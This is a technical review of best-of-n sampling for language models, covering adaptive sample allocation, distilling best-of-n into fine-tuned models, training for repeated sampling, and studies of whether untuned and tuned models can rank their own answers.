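A fixed n also wastes compute on prompts where the first few samples are already good. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) looked for the best n and temperature (how random the sampling is) for each problem in MATH, a set of competition math problems, using Google's small Gemma 2B model. Easier problems needed only a few samples at a low temperature, while harder ones needed more samples and a higher temperature.

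*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) describes a way to divide a fixed number of samples among several prompts. In its introductory example, 95% of samples are good for one prompt and 5% are good for another. Drawing 25 samples for each almost certainly solves the easy prompt and has a 72% chance of solving the hard one, for an average of 1.72 prompts solved. Drawing ten samples for each first, then giving the other 30 to whichever prompt still lacks a good answer, raises the average to 1.87 with the same total, because the hard prompt usually gets 40 samples.

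Real reward models give a range of scores, so a program cannot simply check whether it has found a good answer. AdaBoN first draws the same number of samples for every prompt and uses their scores to estimate each prompt's score distribution. From this it calculates how much each additional sample is likely to raise the prompt's highest score. It then assigns the remaining samples one by one, each to the prompt with the largest expected improvement. This rule gives the best possible division if the estimates are right, because each extra sample for a prompt is expected to add no more than the one before.

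The method adds little delay because the generator runs only twice, once for the first samples and once for the rest. Working out the division took less than a tenth of a second on average, while generating the answers took minutes.

Raman and colleagues tested AdaBoN with twelve combinations of generator and reward model, on batches of five prompts with an average of 120 samples per prompt. Its total score for a batch was higher than that of an equal division of samples 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the combination, where 50% would mean no benefit. It did about as well as equal divisions with 20% more samples, so it saves about a sixth of the computation.

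AdaBoN's saving is modest partly because it uses three-quarters of its samples in the first round, leaving only 150 of the 600 in a batch to reallocate among the prompts. Its win rate rose with the number of prompts per batch, by as much as 15 percentage points between batches of three and batches of 20. It cannot help with a prompt that arrives alone, and it works less well when a few unusually low scores stretch out the distribution. The tests measured only the reward model's scores, not an independent judge's.

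An earlier method by Damani and colleagues trains an extra model to predict from the prompt how much additional sampling will help. According to Raman and colleagues, this method suits large batches with few samples per prompt, but the extra model needs retraining whenever the generator or the subject matter changes. They did not compare this method with their own experimentally.

Any rule for choosing n also has to account for the risk that an imperfect reward model picks worse answers as n grows. AdaBoN treats the reward model's scores as accurate and does not address this risk.

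### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Distilling best-of-n removes all the extra compute at inference. Developers fine-tune the generator until one sample from it resembles the best of n samples from the original. Each query then needs only one sample and no scoring.

The method relies on knowing what the best-of-n distribution looks like. As shown earlier, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer by about $n u^{n-1}$, where u is the share of the original model's answers that score lower. Amini and colleagues' variational best-of-n trains the generator to minimise its KL divergence from this distribution. In a simplified form that worked about as well in their tests, training maximises

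$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log u(y)\big] - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original. This is the RLHF objective with log u in place of the score, so PPO can optimise it. The logarithm makes very bad answers costly: moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd earns as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th.

To estimate u for an answer, the researchers sample a set of answers to the same training prompt from the original model and count how many score lower. They do this once, before training. In an experiment with movie reviews, sampling 32 answers per prompt took ten minutes on one GPU and gave results competitive with those from larger sets. Since n is only a number in the formula, imitating best-of-100 requires no more sampling than imitating best-of-10. The training itself took as long as ordinary PPO,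 so distillation, like RLHF, saves compute overall only if the model then answers many queries.

The review experiment used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and rewarded positive sentiment. Best-of-n itself achieved the best combinations of win rate and KL divergence. Among the trained models, variational best-of-n accounted for half of the best combinations, DPO for 42%, and PPO for 4%. With average reward in place of win rate, variational best-of-n again accounted for half, but PPO did better than DPO.

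In a second experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B to imitate best-of-100 sampling when summarising Reddit posts, and judged the summaries with a larger reward model not used in training. Actual best-of-100 sampling won most often at every sampling temperature, and the imitation came closest. The imitation clearly beat PPO at low temperatures and roughly equalled it at high ones. The training posts were all about relationships, but the model did about as well on other subjects.

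*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, addresses two difficulties of this approach. The first is that KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Minimising it in one direction amounts to supervised fine-tuning on answers selected by best-of-n, and tends to produce a model that spreads its probability too widely. Minimising it in the other direction, as Amini and colleagues do, can make the model concentrate on too few answers. BOND minimises a weighted average of the two. In a summarisation test with n = 8, this brought the model close to the best-of-n distribution by both measures, while minimising either one alone gave worse results on the other.

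The second difficulty is that a large n makes the target hard to estimate. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by repeating selection with a small n. If every answer from a model is already the best of two, the better of two such answers is the best of four, and ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024. Their practical version, J-BOND, compares one answer from the model in training with two from a slowly updated copy of it, and penalises the answer if it scores below both. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning method did at any of four penalty strengths.

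Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN method uses more of the sampled answers. It draws n answers to each training prompt and keeps the best and the worst. It then trains the model to imitate the best answer and to prefer it to the worst by a margin calculated from n. BoNBoN produced the model that imitated best-of-8 in the dialogue test described earlier, where DPO needed much longer answers to reach a similar win rate.

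Amini and colleagues got much weaker results from BoNBoN. It contributed only 4% of the best win-rate combinations on movie reviews, and its performance on summaries dropped sharply at higher temperatures. Different tasks and settings may explain the disagreement. Because the results conflict, a developer cannot assume that a distilled model will match best-of-n and should compare the two before switching.

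Distillation also loses most of the advantages of best-of-n over fine-tuning. It changes the weights, so setting n back to 1 no longer restores the original behaviour, and using a new reward model requires another training run. The developer must choose n in advance and can't raise it for an important query. The reward model also no longer checks the answer the user receives, and there is no other candidate to replace a bad one.

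### Training a model to be sampled many times

Fine-tuning can also make selection more productive. Ordinary training rewards a model for its typical single attempt, which may make it less likely to try unusual approaches that would occasionally succeed. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Chow and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning reduced the share of problems that Gemma 2B solved at least once in 16 attempts from 61.6% to 59.8%.

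They instead reward the model for the answer that best-of-n would select, which shifts training effort to hard problems. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, 32 attempts will almost certainly include a success, so making the model more reliable on that problem gains almost nothing. On a problem it solves 3% of the time, raising that rate to 4% increases the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts from 62% to 73%. Training for 16 attempts in this way raised the HumanEval figure to 67.1%.

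On MATH, the accuracy of best-of-32 with a learned ranker rose from 26.8% to 30.8% after training. A version trained against the correct answers raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 60% to 67%. Since the original model solved 60% of problems at least once but best-of-32 reached only 26.8%, the ranker picked a wrong answer for more than half of the problems the model could solve within 32 attempts. A better ranker could therefore have improved accuracy far more than additional samples.

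Training for best-of-32 also raised the accuracy of single answers from 22% to 26%. One answer from the trained model was then nearly as accurate as the best of 32 from the original, and used a small fraction of the compute per query. If developers can change the weights, these results favour some training first, then using best-of-n only for queries that justify the extra compute.

### How developers use it

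Sessa and colleagues report that Google used J-BOND, a distillation method, to train Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1, whose weights anyone can download. People who run these models get part of the benefit of selection without generating extra samples. Meta also used selection mainly to prepare training data for its Llama models.

In its February 2025 announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported using selection at inference to raise scores on difficult tasks. On the 489 tasks the company could run from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, the model solved 63.7% without this selection and 70.3% when Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke existing tests, and ranked the rest with a scoring model. Part of the selection relied on running tests, which is possible for code but not for most conversation.

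In a post published at the same time, Anthropic reported reaching 84.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by using a learned scoring model and computation equivalent to 256 samples. The released model did not offer this option. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of Claude 4 again listed the two kinds of results separately, with Claude Sonnet 4 scoring 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified normally and 80.2% with parallel attempts and a scoring model.

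## Can an untuned model rank its own outputs?

If a generator could rank its own answers, best-of-n would need neither a reward model nor the human comparisons used to train one. Most tests since 2024 have found that language models choose among their own answers little better than chance. Many fine-tuned chat models do no better, though, so these results alone do not show that a lack of tuning causes the problem.

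### Two ways to rank without training

The ranking method that takes the least computation reuses the probabilities from generation and returns the answer with the highest log-likelihood. This favours short answers, which is corrected by dividing by the number of tokens to get the length-normalised log-likelihood. Other scores measure certainty, meaning how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few tokens at each step.

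Alternatively, the program can list all the candidates in a new prompt and ask the model to pick the best one, or it can show one candidate at a time and ask whether it is correct. With single candidates, the program usually compares the probabilities of the tokens for "yes" and "no", which gives a score known as P(True). An untuned model does not reliably follow instructions, so the prompt has to start with a few worked examples for it to continue.

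*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) gives an example with GPT-4.1, a tuned OpenAI model. In four sampled answers to the question of which US state produces the most peaches, the model said California, which is correct, three times and Georgia once. When shown one answer at a time, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.98 or 0.99 for the California answers and 0.42 for Georgia, so a program that returned the highest-scoring answer would have been right.

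An untuned model may rank its own outputs badly because it lacks an ability that tuning provides, because language models in general are poor judges of their own answers, or because the task is too hard for any model to rank well. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing untuned and tuned versions of the same model, and comparing performance on easy and hard choices. Most of the tuned models in these studies are chat or reasoning models trained to answer questions, not to rank answers, so their failures are not evidence against reward models, which are trained on comparisons.

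### Ranking by probability

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether models give higher probability to the answers people prefer. They took samples of 1,000 examples from public preference datasets and computed each model's ranking accuracy. A pair counts as correct if

$$\pi(y_w \mid x) \ge \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the other. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy by raw log-likelihood first and by length-normalised log-likelihood second.

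| Model | Anthropic dialogues | AlpacaFarm | Synthetic Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B (untuned) | 46.4% / 51.0% | 40.2% / 50.2% | 69.5% / 90.3% |
| Llama-2 7B (untuned) | 46.3% / 52.1% | 42.1% / 53.0% | 77.9% / 93.6% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 46.2% / 52.0% | 40.2% / 53.4% | 75.4% / 94.5% |
| Gemma 7B (untuned) | 46.5% / 51.9% | 40.4% / 53.6% | 76.9% / 93.1% |
| Gemma 7B IT (tuned) | 46.7% / 52.5% | 39.1% / 55.6% | 76.5% / 56.6% |

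The raw scores fall below 50% partly because people tend to prefer longer answers, which usually have lower log-likelihoods. An answer of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 has a log-likelihood of −100. One of 150 tokens with an average of −0.8 has −120, so it ranks lower even though its tokens were easier to predict on average. Normalising for length removes this length penalty, but the untuned models still reach only about 50–54% accuracy on the first two datasets. The standard error on 1,000 pairs is about 1.6 points, so many of these figures are hard to distinguish from guessing.

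Other datasets gave no better results. On UltraFeedback, a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order. Random ordering would succeed about 4% of the time, and the untuned models scored 2–3% after normalising for length. On pairs of Reddit comments, their normalised accuracy was 41–45% on the test split and 56–58% on the training split, so small differences from 50% are unreliable in either direction.

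Synthetic Instruct, a set of machine-written answers, is the exception. Most models ranked over 80% of its pairs correctly when their probabilities were normalised for length, and several exceeded 90%. Probability can evidently separate some good answers from bad ones, but a developer can't assume it will do so on a new task.

Chat tuning made almost no difference to Llama-2. In a separate AlpacaFarm comparison that included ties, four preference-tuned models had ranking accuracies of 40–42% using raw log-likelihood and 53–54% using length-normalised log-likelihood. Such low accuracy is surprising for DPO, which trains a model to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would usually bring raw accuracy on the same data above 90%. In practice, a DPO run on Pythia 2.8B had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially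 misranked pairs when validation loss reached its minimum.

DPO's loss depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model, so it can fall a long way without the model reversing its ranking of two answers. Suppose the reference model favours the worse answer by 20 nats, or 0.2 nats per token over 100 tokens. With a common setting of β = 0.1, the loss on this pair starts at 0.69 and must fall to 0.13 before the better answer becomes more probable. Training can therefore improve what a model writes without making its probabilities rank answers well. Late in this kind of training, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate of the model's answers fell.

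These pairs are only indirect evidence about best-of-n. Best-of-n ranks samples from the generator itself, but most of the answers in these pairs came from other models or from people. The Anthropic dialogues came from 52-billion-parameter models, and Reddit users wrote the Reddit answers.

### Certainty and the difference between easy questions and good answers

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested scores of this kind on models' own answers. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the same idea as ranking accuracy, applied to pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

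A score can have a high AUROC and still be useless for best-of-n. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets nine answers right on the easy question, and all ten score one. It gets one right on the hard question, and all ten score zero. Pooling the 20 answers gives an AUROC of 0.9, because most correct answers belong to the easy question. Within each question, every answer has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. Best-of-n chooses among answers to one question, so only the AUROC within a question matters.

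The researchers computed four certainty scores for five recent reasoning models, all tuned, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For every model, all four scores were better at identifying which questions the model tends to get right than which of its answers to a given question were correct. When comparing answers to the same question, all four scores were near chance for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and two were near or below chance for both Qwen3 models and the larger Gemma 4 model. The smaller Gemma 4 model did comparatively well.

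Certainty also reflects features of the text unrelated to quality. Digits, punctuation and formatting had higher average certainty than ordinary words, as did the later pieces of words that the tokenizer splits, so a response with more numbers can score higher without being more accurate. Certainty carried some information about correctness, mostly near the end of the response. For four of the five models, scoring only the final answer gave the best AUROC within a question.

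*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and took a vote on the final answer. Weighting votes by a certainty score raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 31.6% to 32.2%, but lowered it from 16.2% to 14.7% on a broader set of exam questions.

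### Asking a model to choose

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, compared a model's choice among its own answers with a random choice among the same answers. For each question the procedure was:

1. Sample four answers at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Pick one at random and grade it.
3. Show the model all four, after a few worked examples, and have it name the best one.
4. Grade the model's choice and subtract the grade of the random pick.

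A positive average means the model chose better than chance. The random pick and the model's choice come from the same four answers, so a better generator does not automatically get a larger difference.

The researchers tested five untuned Llama models and nine tuned models, including GPT-4-turbo, on four tasks: 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 17,944 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 817 TruthfulQA questions that invite common misconceptions, and 160 open-ended requests from MT-Bench, which GPT-4 graded out of ten. By their count, a model's choice among its own answers was not significantly better than a random pick in 54 of 56 tests.

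The largest change was a drop on TriviaQA, where a random answer from the untuned Llama-2 7B was correct 37.1% of the time but the answer it chose was correct only 20.2% of the time. Trouble with the format explains part of the drop. In 25.8% of cases the model did not name one of the four answers, and the researchers graded it as if it had chosen the worst one. Counting those cases at the model's average accuracy instead would raise the result to at most about 30%, still below the random pick. The two significant gains were also on TriviaQA, by the untuned Llama-2 70B, which improved from 53.2% to 56.4%, and by GPT-3.5-turbo.

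Jiang and colleagues tried several ways to get better choices from the Llama-2 chat models. Doubling or tripling the number of worked examples, adding explanations to them and rewording the prompt made little difference. Having the model score each answer separately gave similar results.

Two models from Google's FLAN family did better. Flan-T5-XXL gained 5.8 points on TriviaQA and 6.0 on TruthfulQA by choosing among its own answers, and Flan-UL2 gained 4.2 and 4.8. These models were pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text, while the Llama and GPT models were pretrained to predict the next token. The researchers suggest that this difference may matter, but caution that the training data differed as well. The FLAN models were also instruction-tuned, and instruction data often includes many classification tasks, which resemble choosing from a list. Some tuned models can therefore rank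 their own answers to a useful degree, but it is unclear which part of their training made this possible.

### What 54 non-significant results mean

The null hypothesis in each test was that the model's choice is no better than a random pick. Failing to reject it means that chance alone could plausibly have produced the result. This doesn't prove that the model cannot rank, because a small real ability could often have produced the same result.

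On GSM8K, for example, the untuned Llama-2 70B scored 44.0% when its answers were picked at random and 46.2% when it picked them itself, a gain of about 29 correct answers out of 1,319. The reported p-value is 0.12, so a model with no ability to choose would do this well about 12% of the time. Both statistically significant gains were on TriviaQA, which has over 13 times as many questions. MT-Bench has only 160 requests, so it could have detected only a large effect.

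The results also look less negative when taken together. The researchers name Llama-3 70B, its instruction-tuned version, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo as some of the strongest models they tested. Choosing came out ahead in 14 of the 15 tests of these four, while models with no ability to choose well would come out ahead in about half. Singling out these models after seeing the results exaggerates the pattern, but the pattern still fits a weak ability better than none.

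Gains can also be small because all four samples are right or all four are wrong, in which case even perfect ranking can't improve accuracy. So we can conclude only that these models gained little from choosing among four of their own answers, at most about three points in accuracy for the Llama and GPT models.

### Newer tests of self-evaluation

The title of Kapikiran and colleagues' paper suggests a more favourable answer. They tested GPT-4.1 and four open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on general knowledge, academic and medical questions. Smaller models were less accurate, but the AUROC of their confidence was about as high as that of larger ones. With the best method for each model and dataset, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.74. However, all five models were tuned, and the AUROC compares answers to different questions. The results therefore show that small models can identify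 some of the questions they probably got wrong, which helps a system decide when to decline to answer, but not that they can pick the best of several answers to the same question.

The study also had the models choose among four of their own answers, which is closer to best-of-n. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, the chosen answer was correct more often than a single answer produced by greedy decoding. The gain was largest for GPT-4.1, at 8 to 9 points on two datasets and 3 on the third. For Ministral-3-3B, the smallest model, the change ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.1. The models' choices were also correct more often than the answers with the highest log-likelihood in 14 of 15 cases, by up to 4.4 points. Without a comparison to a random pick from the same four answers, it is uncertain how much of the gain came from good choices.

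Studies that ask a model directly whether its answer is correct give mixed results, and they again test tuned models and compare answers to different questions. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) tested five widely used models on questions about tables. On the harder of two benchmarks, this kind of direct question, called P(True), had an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.77, and was worse than chance for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sampling several answers and measuring how often they agreed gave 0.81 to 0.86 on the models tested. Measuring agreement is therefore the better training-free method when answers are short enough to match exactly. It cannot rank essays or conversational replies, because no two samples are the same.

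Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, used yes/no self-evaluation to filter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions to 300 GSM8K problems. The model solved 63.0% of the problems. Of the roughly three-quarters of solutions with the highest probability of "yes", 63.3% were correct, which is no real improvement.

*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to the choice that best-of-n requires. Thirteen models each wrote two solutions to a problem, chose the better one and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these choices with the majority vote of three other language models. Across 17,420 choices, average confidence was only half a point higher when the model agreed with the judges than when it disagreed. In 21 of 52 combinations of model and dataset,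 it was higher when the model disagreed. Stated confidence clearly contained very little information, although the judges are an imperfect standard, since they were unanimous on only 53–75% of problems.

The choices themselves were somewhat better. The eleven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters agreed with the judges between 49.5% and 62.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Untuned and tuned versions of the same model

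Woo and colleagues tested both the untuned and instruction-tuned versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The untuned version agreed with the judges on 55.6% of its choices, and the instruction-tuned version on 59.9%. With about 840 problems per model, the gap is just under two standard errors, which suggests that tuning helps but doesn't establish it. The untuned version also agreed with the judges more often than five of the ten tuned models of similar size, including a version of Qwen2.5 tuned for mathematics, which scored 50.6%.

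A ranker with 55.6% accuracy would do better than chance, but still poorly. By the earlier formula linking ranking accuracy to quality, using it to choose from 16 samples would improve quality by about 0.3 standard deviations. A reward model that orders 70% of pairs correctly gains slightly more from only two samples.

Jiang and colleagues' experiment provides five more pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost by choosing an answer itself.

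| Model | GSM8K, untuned | GSM8K, chat-tuned | TriviaQA, untuned | TriviaQA, chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.6 | −2.8 | −16.9 | −0.1 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | −5.5 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | +2.2 | −5.9 | +3.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | −3.6 | +1.0 | −2.3 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | +1.1 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Chat tuning gave no general advantage. Including TruthfulQA, the untuned version did better in nine of 15 comparisons and the tuned version in five, with one tie. Tuning helped the two smallest models on trivia, though for Llama-2 7B at least some of the improvement probably came from naming an answer in the required format. The comparison is not perfectly even, because each model chose among its own answers and the tuned models' answers were often better to begin with.

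Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models, including untuned and tuned versions of the newer Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Each model judged whether solutions were correct, after writing out its reasoning. The researchers measured the gain from keeping only accepted solutions:

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{share of accepted solutions that are correct} - \text{share of all solutions that are correct}$$

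If 60% of a model's solutions are correct, and 75% of the solutions it accepts are correct, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model judged its own solutions and largest when it judged those of an unrelated model. More accurate models did not gain more from checking themselves, and they were more likely to accept a wrong solution if they had written it.

Lu and colleagues found that training for reasoning made models less able to improve their own results but more useful for judging solutions from other model families. They suggest that reasoning models already check their work while answering, so a second check adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the tuned Qwen3 models, but in only 1–2% of those from the tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They also cite earlier work by Song and colleagues, who studied only untuned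 models and found that the gain from self-checking grew with the amount of pretraining.

The most favourable result for an untuned model comes from *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026). Given a few examples, Qwen3-4B-Base predicted the scores that GPT-5.4 would give its own answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it reached 0.70, 0.52 and 0.50 on three sets of open-ended requests, well above random guessing. Training on 160 examples raised these figures to 0.75, 0.61 and 0.61. The paper concludes that pretraining had already produced most of the ability.

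This measure is also an imperfect guide to ranking because it rewards predictions that are numerically close to the judge's scores. A model can do fairly well by predicting a typical score every time, but it could not then order two answers to the same request. Some of the attributes are also easier to predict than quality. Verbosity, for example, depends largely on length. The result strongly suggests that untuned models have some information about the quality of their answers, but it does not show whether that information is precise enough to choose among similar samples.

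The direct comparisons indicate that untuned models rank their own answers poorly with the methods tested so far. They do not show that the lack of tuning is the cause, since ordinary chat or reasoning tuning often doesn't fix the problem and sometimes makes it worse. The largest models compared have about 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the untuned versions of today's strongest models.

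### Whether hard tasks are to blame

Jiang and colleagues also tested the models on easier choices. On TriviaQA, they replaced a model's wrong answers with correct answers to other questions, so that a question about a person might have the name of a city among its options. On GSM8K, they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100. The models chose much better on TriviaQA, beating random picks by a wide margin, and somewhat better on GSM8K. The models could therefore follow the selection prompt and reject obviously wrong answers, but they struggled with wrong answers they had produced themselves, which are usually plausible.

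Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on mathematical and logical tasks than on factual ones. Anyone can check a Sudoku solution against the rules, whereas checking a fact requires knowing it. Even on the mathematical and logical tasks, models gained little from checking their own solutions.

A low success rate does not by itself make self-evaluation worse. In Voss's study, GPT-4o answered 76% of questions correctly on the easier benchmark, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52. On the harder benchmark, it answered only 36% correctly, but the AUROC was 0.72. Kapikiran and colleagues likewise found no consistent fall in AUROC as questions became more specialised and accuracy dropped. Both results compare different questions, so they are weak evidence about choosing among answers to one question. The experiment with replaced answers is better evidence about that choice,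 and it suggests that the plausibility of the wrong answers matters more than the model's success rate on the question.

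## Why does self-ranking fail, and what does training a ranker add?

A model's probabilities rank answers badly mainly because they measure how common a text is, and common texts are often mediocre or wrong. If the model is instead asked to judge its answers, the error that produced an answer can also lead it to approve that answer, and small changes in the question can change the verdict. Most of these causes affect chat models as well as untuned ones, which fits the finding that chat tuning seldom makes a model better at choosing among its own answers. Training a ranker on comparisons changes what it learns from and usually which part of the network produces the score.

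### Common answers and good answers

The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation the probability it has in the training text. Suppose 60% of the web pages that ask how much of their brains people use repeat the ten percent myth, and 40% correct it. A perfect predictor gives the myth a probability of 0.6. A program that draws 16 answers and returns the most probable one will almost always return the myth, and better prediction cannot change that.

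Before fine-tuning, the Google dialogue model described in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) ranked its own replies. It generated 16 and returned the one with the best score based on log-likelihood and length. Scaling the model from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised the share of replies that raters considered safe only from 84.8% to 88.0%, while fine-tuning brought even the smallest model to 93.8%. The researchers had expected scale to do little for safety, because the pretraining text contains both safe and unsafe replies and the model is trained to predict both.

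An answer can also be common because it fits almost anywhere. Thoppilan and colleagues cite GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", and whose replies scored 70% for making sense. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used a score that corrects for this by comparing the probability of an answer $a$ after the question $q$ with its probability without the question:

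$$\text{score} = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.01 both with and without the question, it scores zero. A specific answer with a probability of 0.0001 with the question and 0.0000001 without it scores 6.9, even though it is the less probable reply. The score also helps when answers differ greatly in length, because a long answer is improbable with or without the question, so most of the length penalty cancels. It doesn't help with the myth, because the myth is both popular and specific to the question.

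### Length and wording

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens reduces the bias of raw log-likelihood towards short answers. Askell and colleagues found that it made comparisons significantly more accurate when lengths differed. However, padding an answer with easily predicted tokens can raise its average. If ten tokens have an average log-probability of −1, adding ten more at −0.2 each raises the average to −0.6 without improving the answer.

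Neither correction accounts for the many ways to word an answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, spread evenly over six wordings, and a wrong answer 40% of the time, spread evenly over two. Each right wording has a probability of 0.1 and each wrong one 0.2, so the most probable texts are wrong. Adding up the probabilities of wordings with the same meaning would rank the right answer first. This may be one reason measuring agreement between samples worked better than direct self-evaluation in Voss's tests on tables.

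### Errors that pass their own check

Asking the model to judge an answer avoids the problem of wording, but the judgement draws on the same knowledge as the answer. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 80% of samples and, when asked whether Sydney is correct, gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. With eight samples, at least one will almost certainly be Sydney, and the program will return it. Self-ranking therefore raises the error rate on this question from 80% to nearly 100%.

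The same process helps when the model is usually right, as in the earlier peach example, where GPT-4.1's own scores distinguished its one wrong answer from the others. Self-ranking therefore tends to improve answers to questions the model mostly gets right and worsen answers to those it mostly gets wrong. Over a mixed set of questions, the two effects can largely cancel, which would produce the small average gains Jiang and colleagues measured.

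Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of an unrelated model. This is the best evidence that a model makes the same errors when judging as when generating. A reward model built from the generator's own network also starts with those errors, and training on human comparisons corrects only the ones that the labellers notice.

### The form of the question

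Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three kinds of judging prompt on RM-Bench, where a ranker has to identify the better of two answers. Asking separately whether each answer was good, then comparing the probabilities of "yes", gave an accuracy of 64.6%. Asking whether the second answer was better than the first gave 61.4%, and asking for a score from 1 to 10 gave 44.2%. Whole-number scores often tie, which probably explains part of the scoring prompt's low accuracy. The pairwise prompt told the model to say "no" if the second answer was worse or equally good, so it favoured the first answer whenever the model rated the two equally.

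A model's bias towards one position can hide its ability to tell which answer is better. Suppose the log-odds of its choice are 0.5 in favour of the better answer, plus 1.0 in favour of whichever answer comes first. The model then always favours the first answer, so if the order is random, it does no better than chance. Asking again with the order reversed and adding the log-odds for each answer cancels the position effect, and the better answer always wins.

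Format is likely to affect an untuned model more than it affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been trained to follow instructions. An untuned model can infer what a judging prompt calls for only from patterns in its training text. In Jiang and colleagues' trivia test, for example, the untuned Llama-2 7B often failed to name any of the options.

### Is the knowledge absent or hard to read out?

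A model that ranks answers badly may still contain the information needed to rank them well. Askell and colleagues found some evidence for this in untuned models with up to 52 billion parameters. They wrote roughly 200 pairs of answers that differed in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, and checked whether the models gave the better one a higher score by the formula above. Placing 14 sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before each question clearly raised accuracy, and the improvement grew with model size. The conversations didn't change the weights, so the larger models already contained some of this information.

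Li and colleagues make a much stronger claim: any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an expert's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. It has four steps:

1. Treat writing as a series of choices. The state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each choice adds a token $a$.
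2. Assume that the people who wrote the training text chose tokens with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after choosing $a$, including a bonus for keeping choices varied, and α sets how random the choices are.

3. Find the $Q$ that makes the training text most probable. Pretraining already does this. A language model computes its probabilities by the same formula from raw token scores called logits, so the logits can serve as $Q$.
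4. Recover the reward for one token by subtracting the value $V$ of the state $s'$ to which it leads:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}$$

When the rewards for a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ are added up, the values of all the intermediate states cancel:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the endogenous reward orders answers exactly as raw log-likelihood does, with the same bias towards common and short answers. Chen and colleagues had already found that untuned models ranking answers by this score did no better than chance on most preference data.

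The derivation is mathematically sound, so the disagreement is about its second step. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the result assumes the training data are nearly optimal expert demonstrations. That is reasonable for a small set of carefully written answers, but not for the web, where many authors are mistaken or have aims other than helping a reader. The reward that best explains web text therefore favors writing that resembles it, even when that writing is wrong or unhelpful.

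Li and colleagues also acknowledge that many different rewards would explain the same behaviour, so the true one cannot be recovered exactly. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that adding a rule that picks the mathematically smallest reward makes the endogenous reward unique. However, this gives no reason to think that people's preferences follow the rule.

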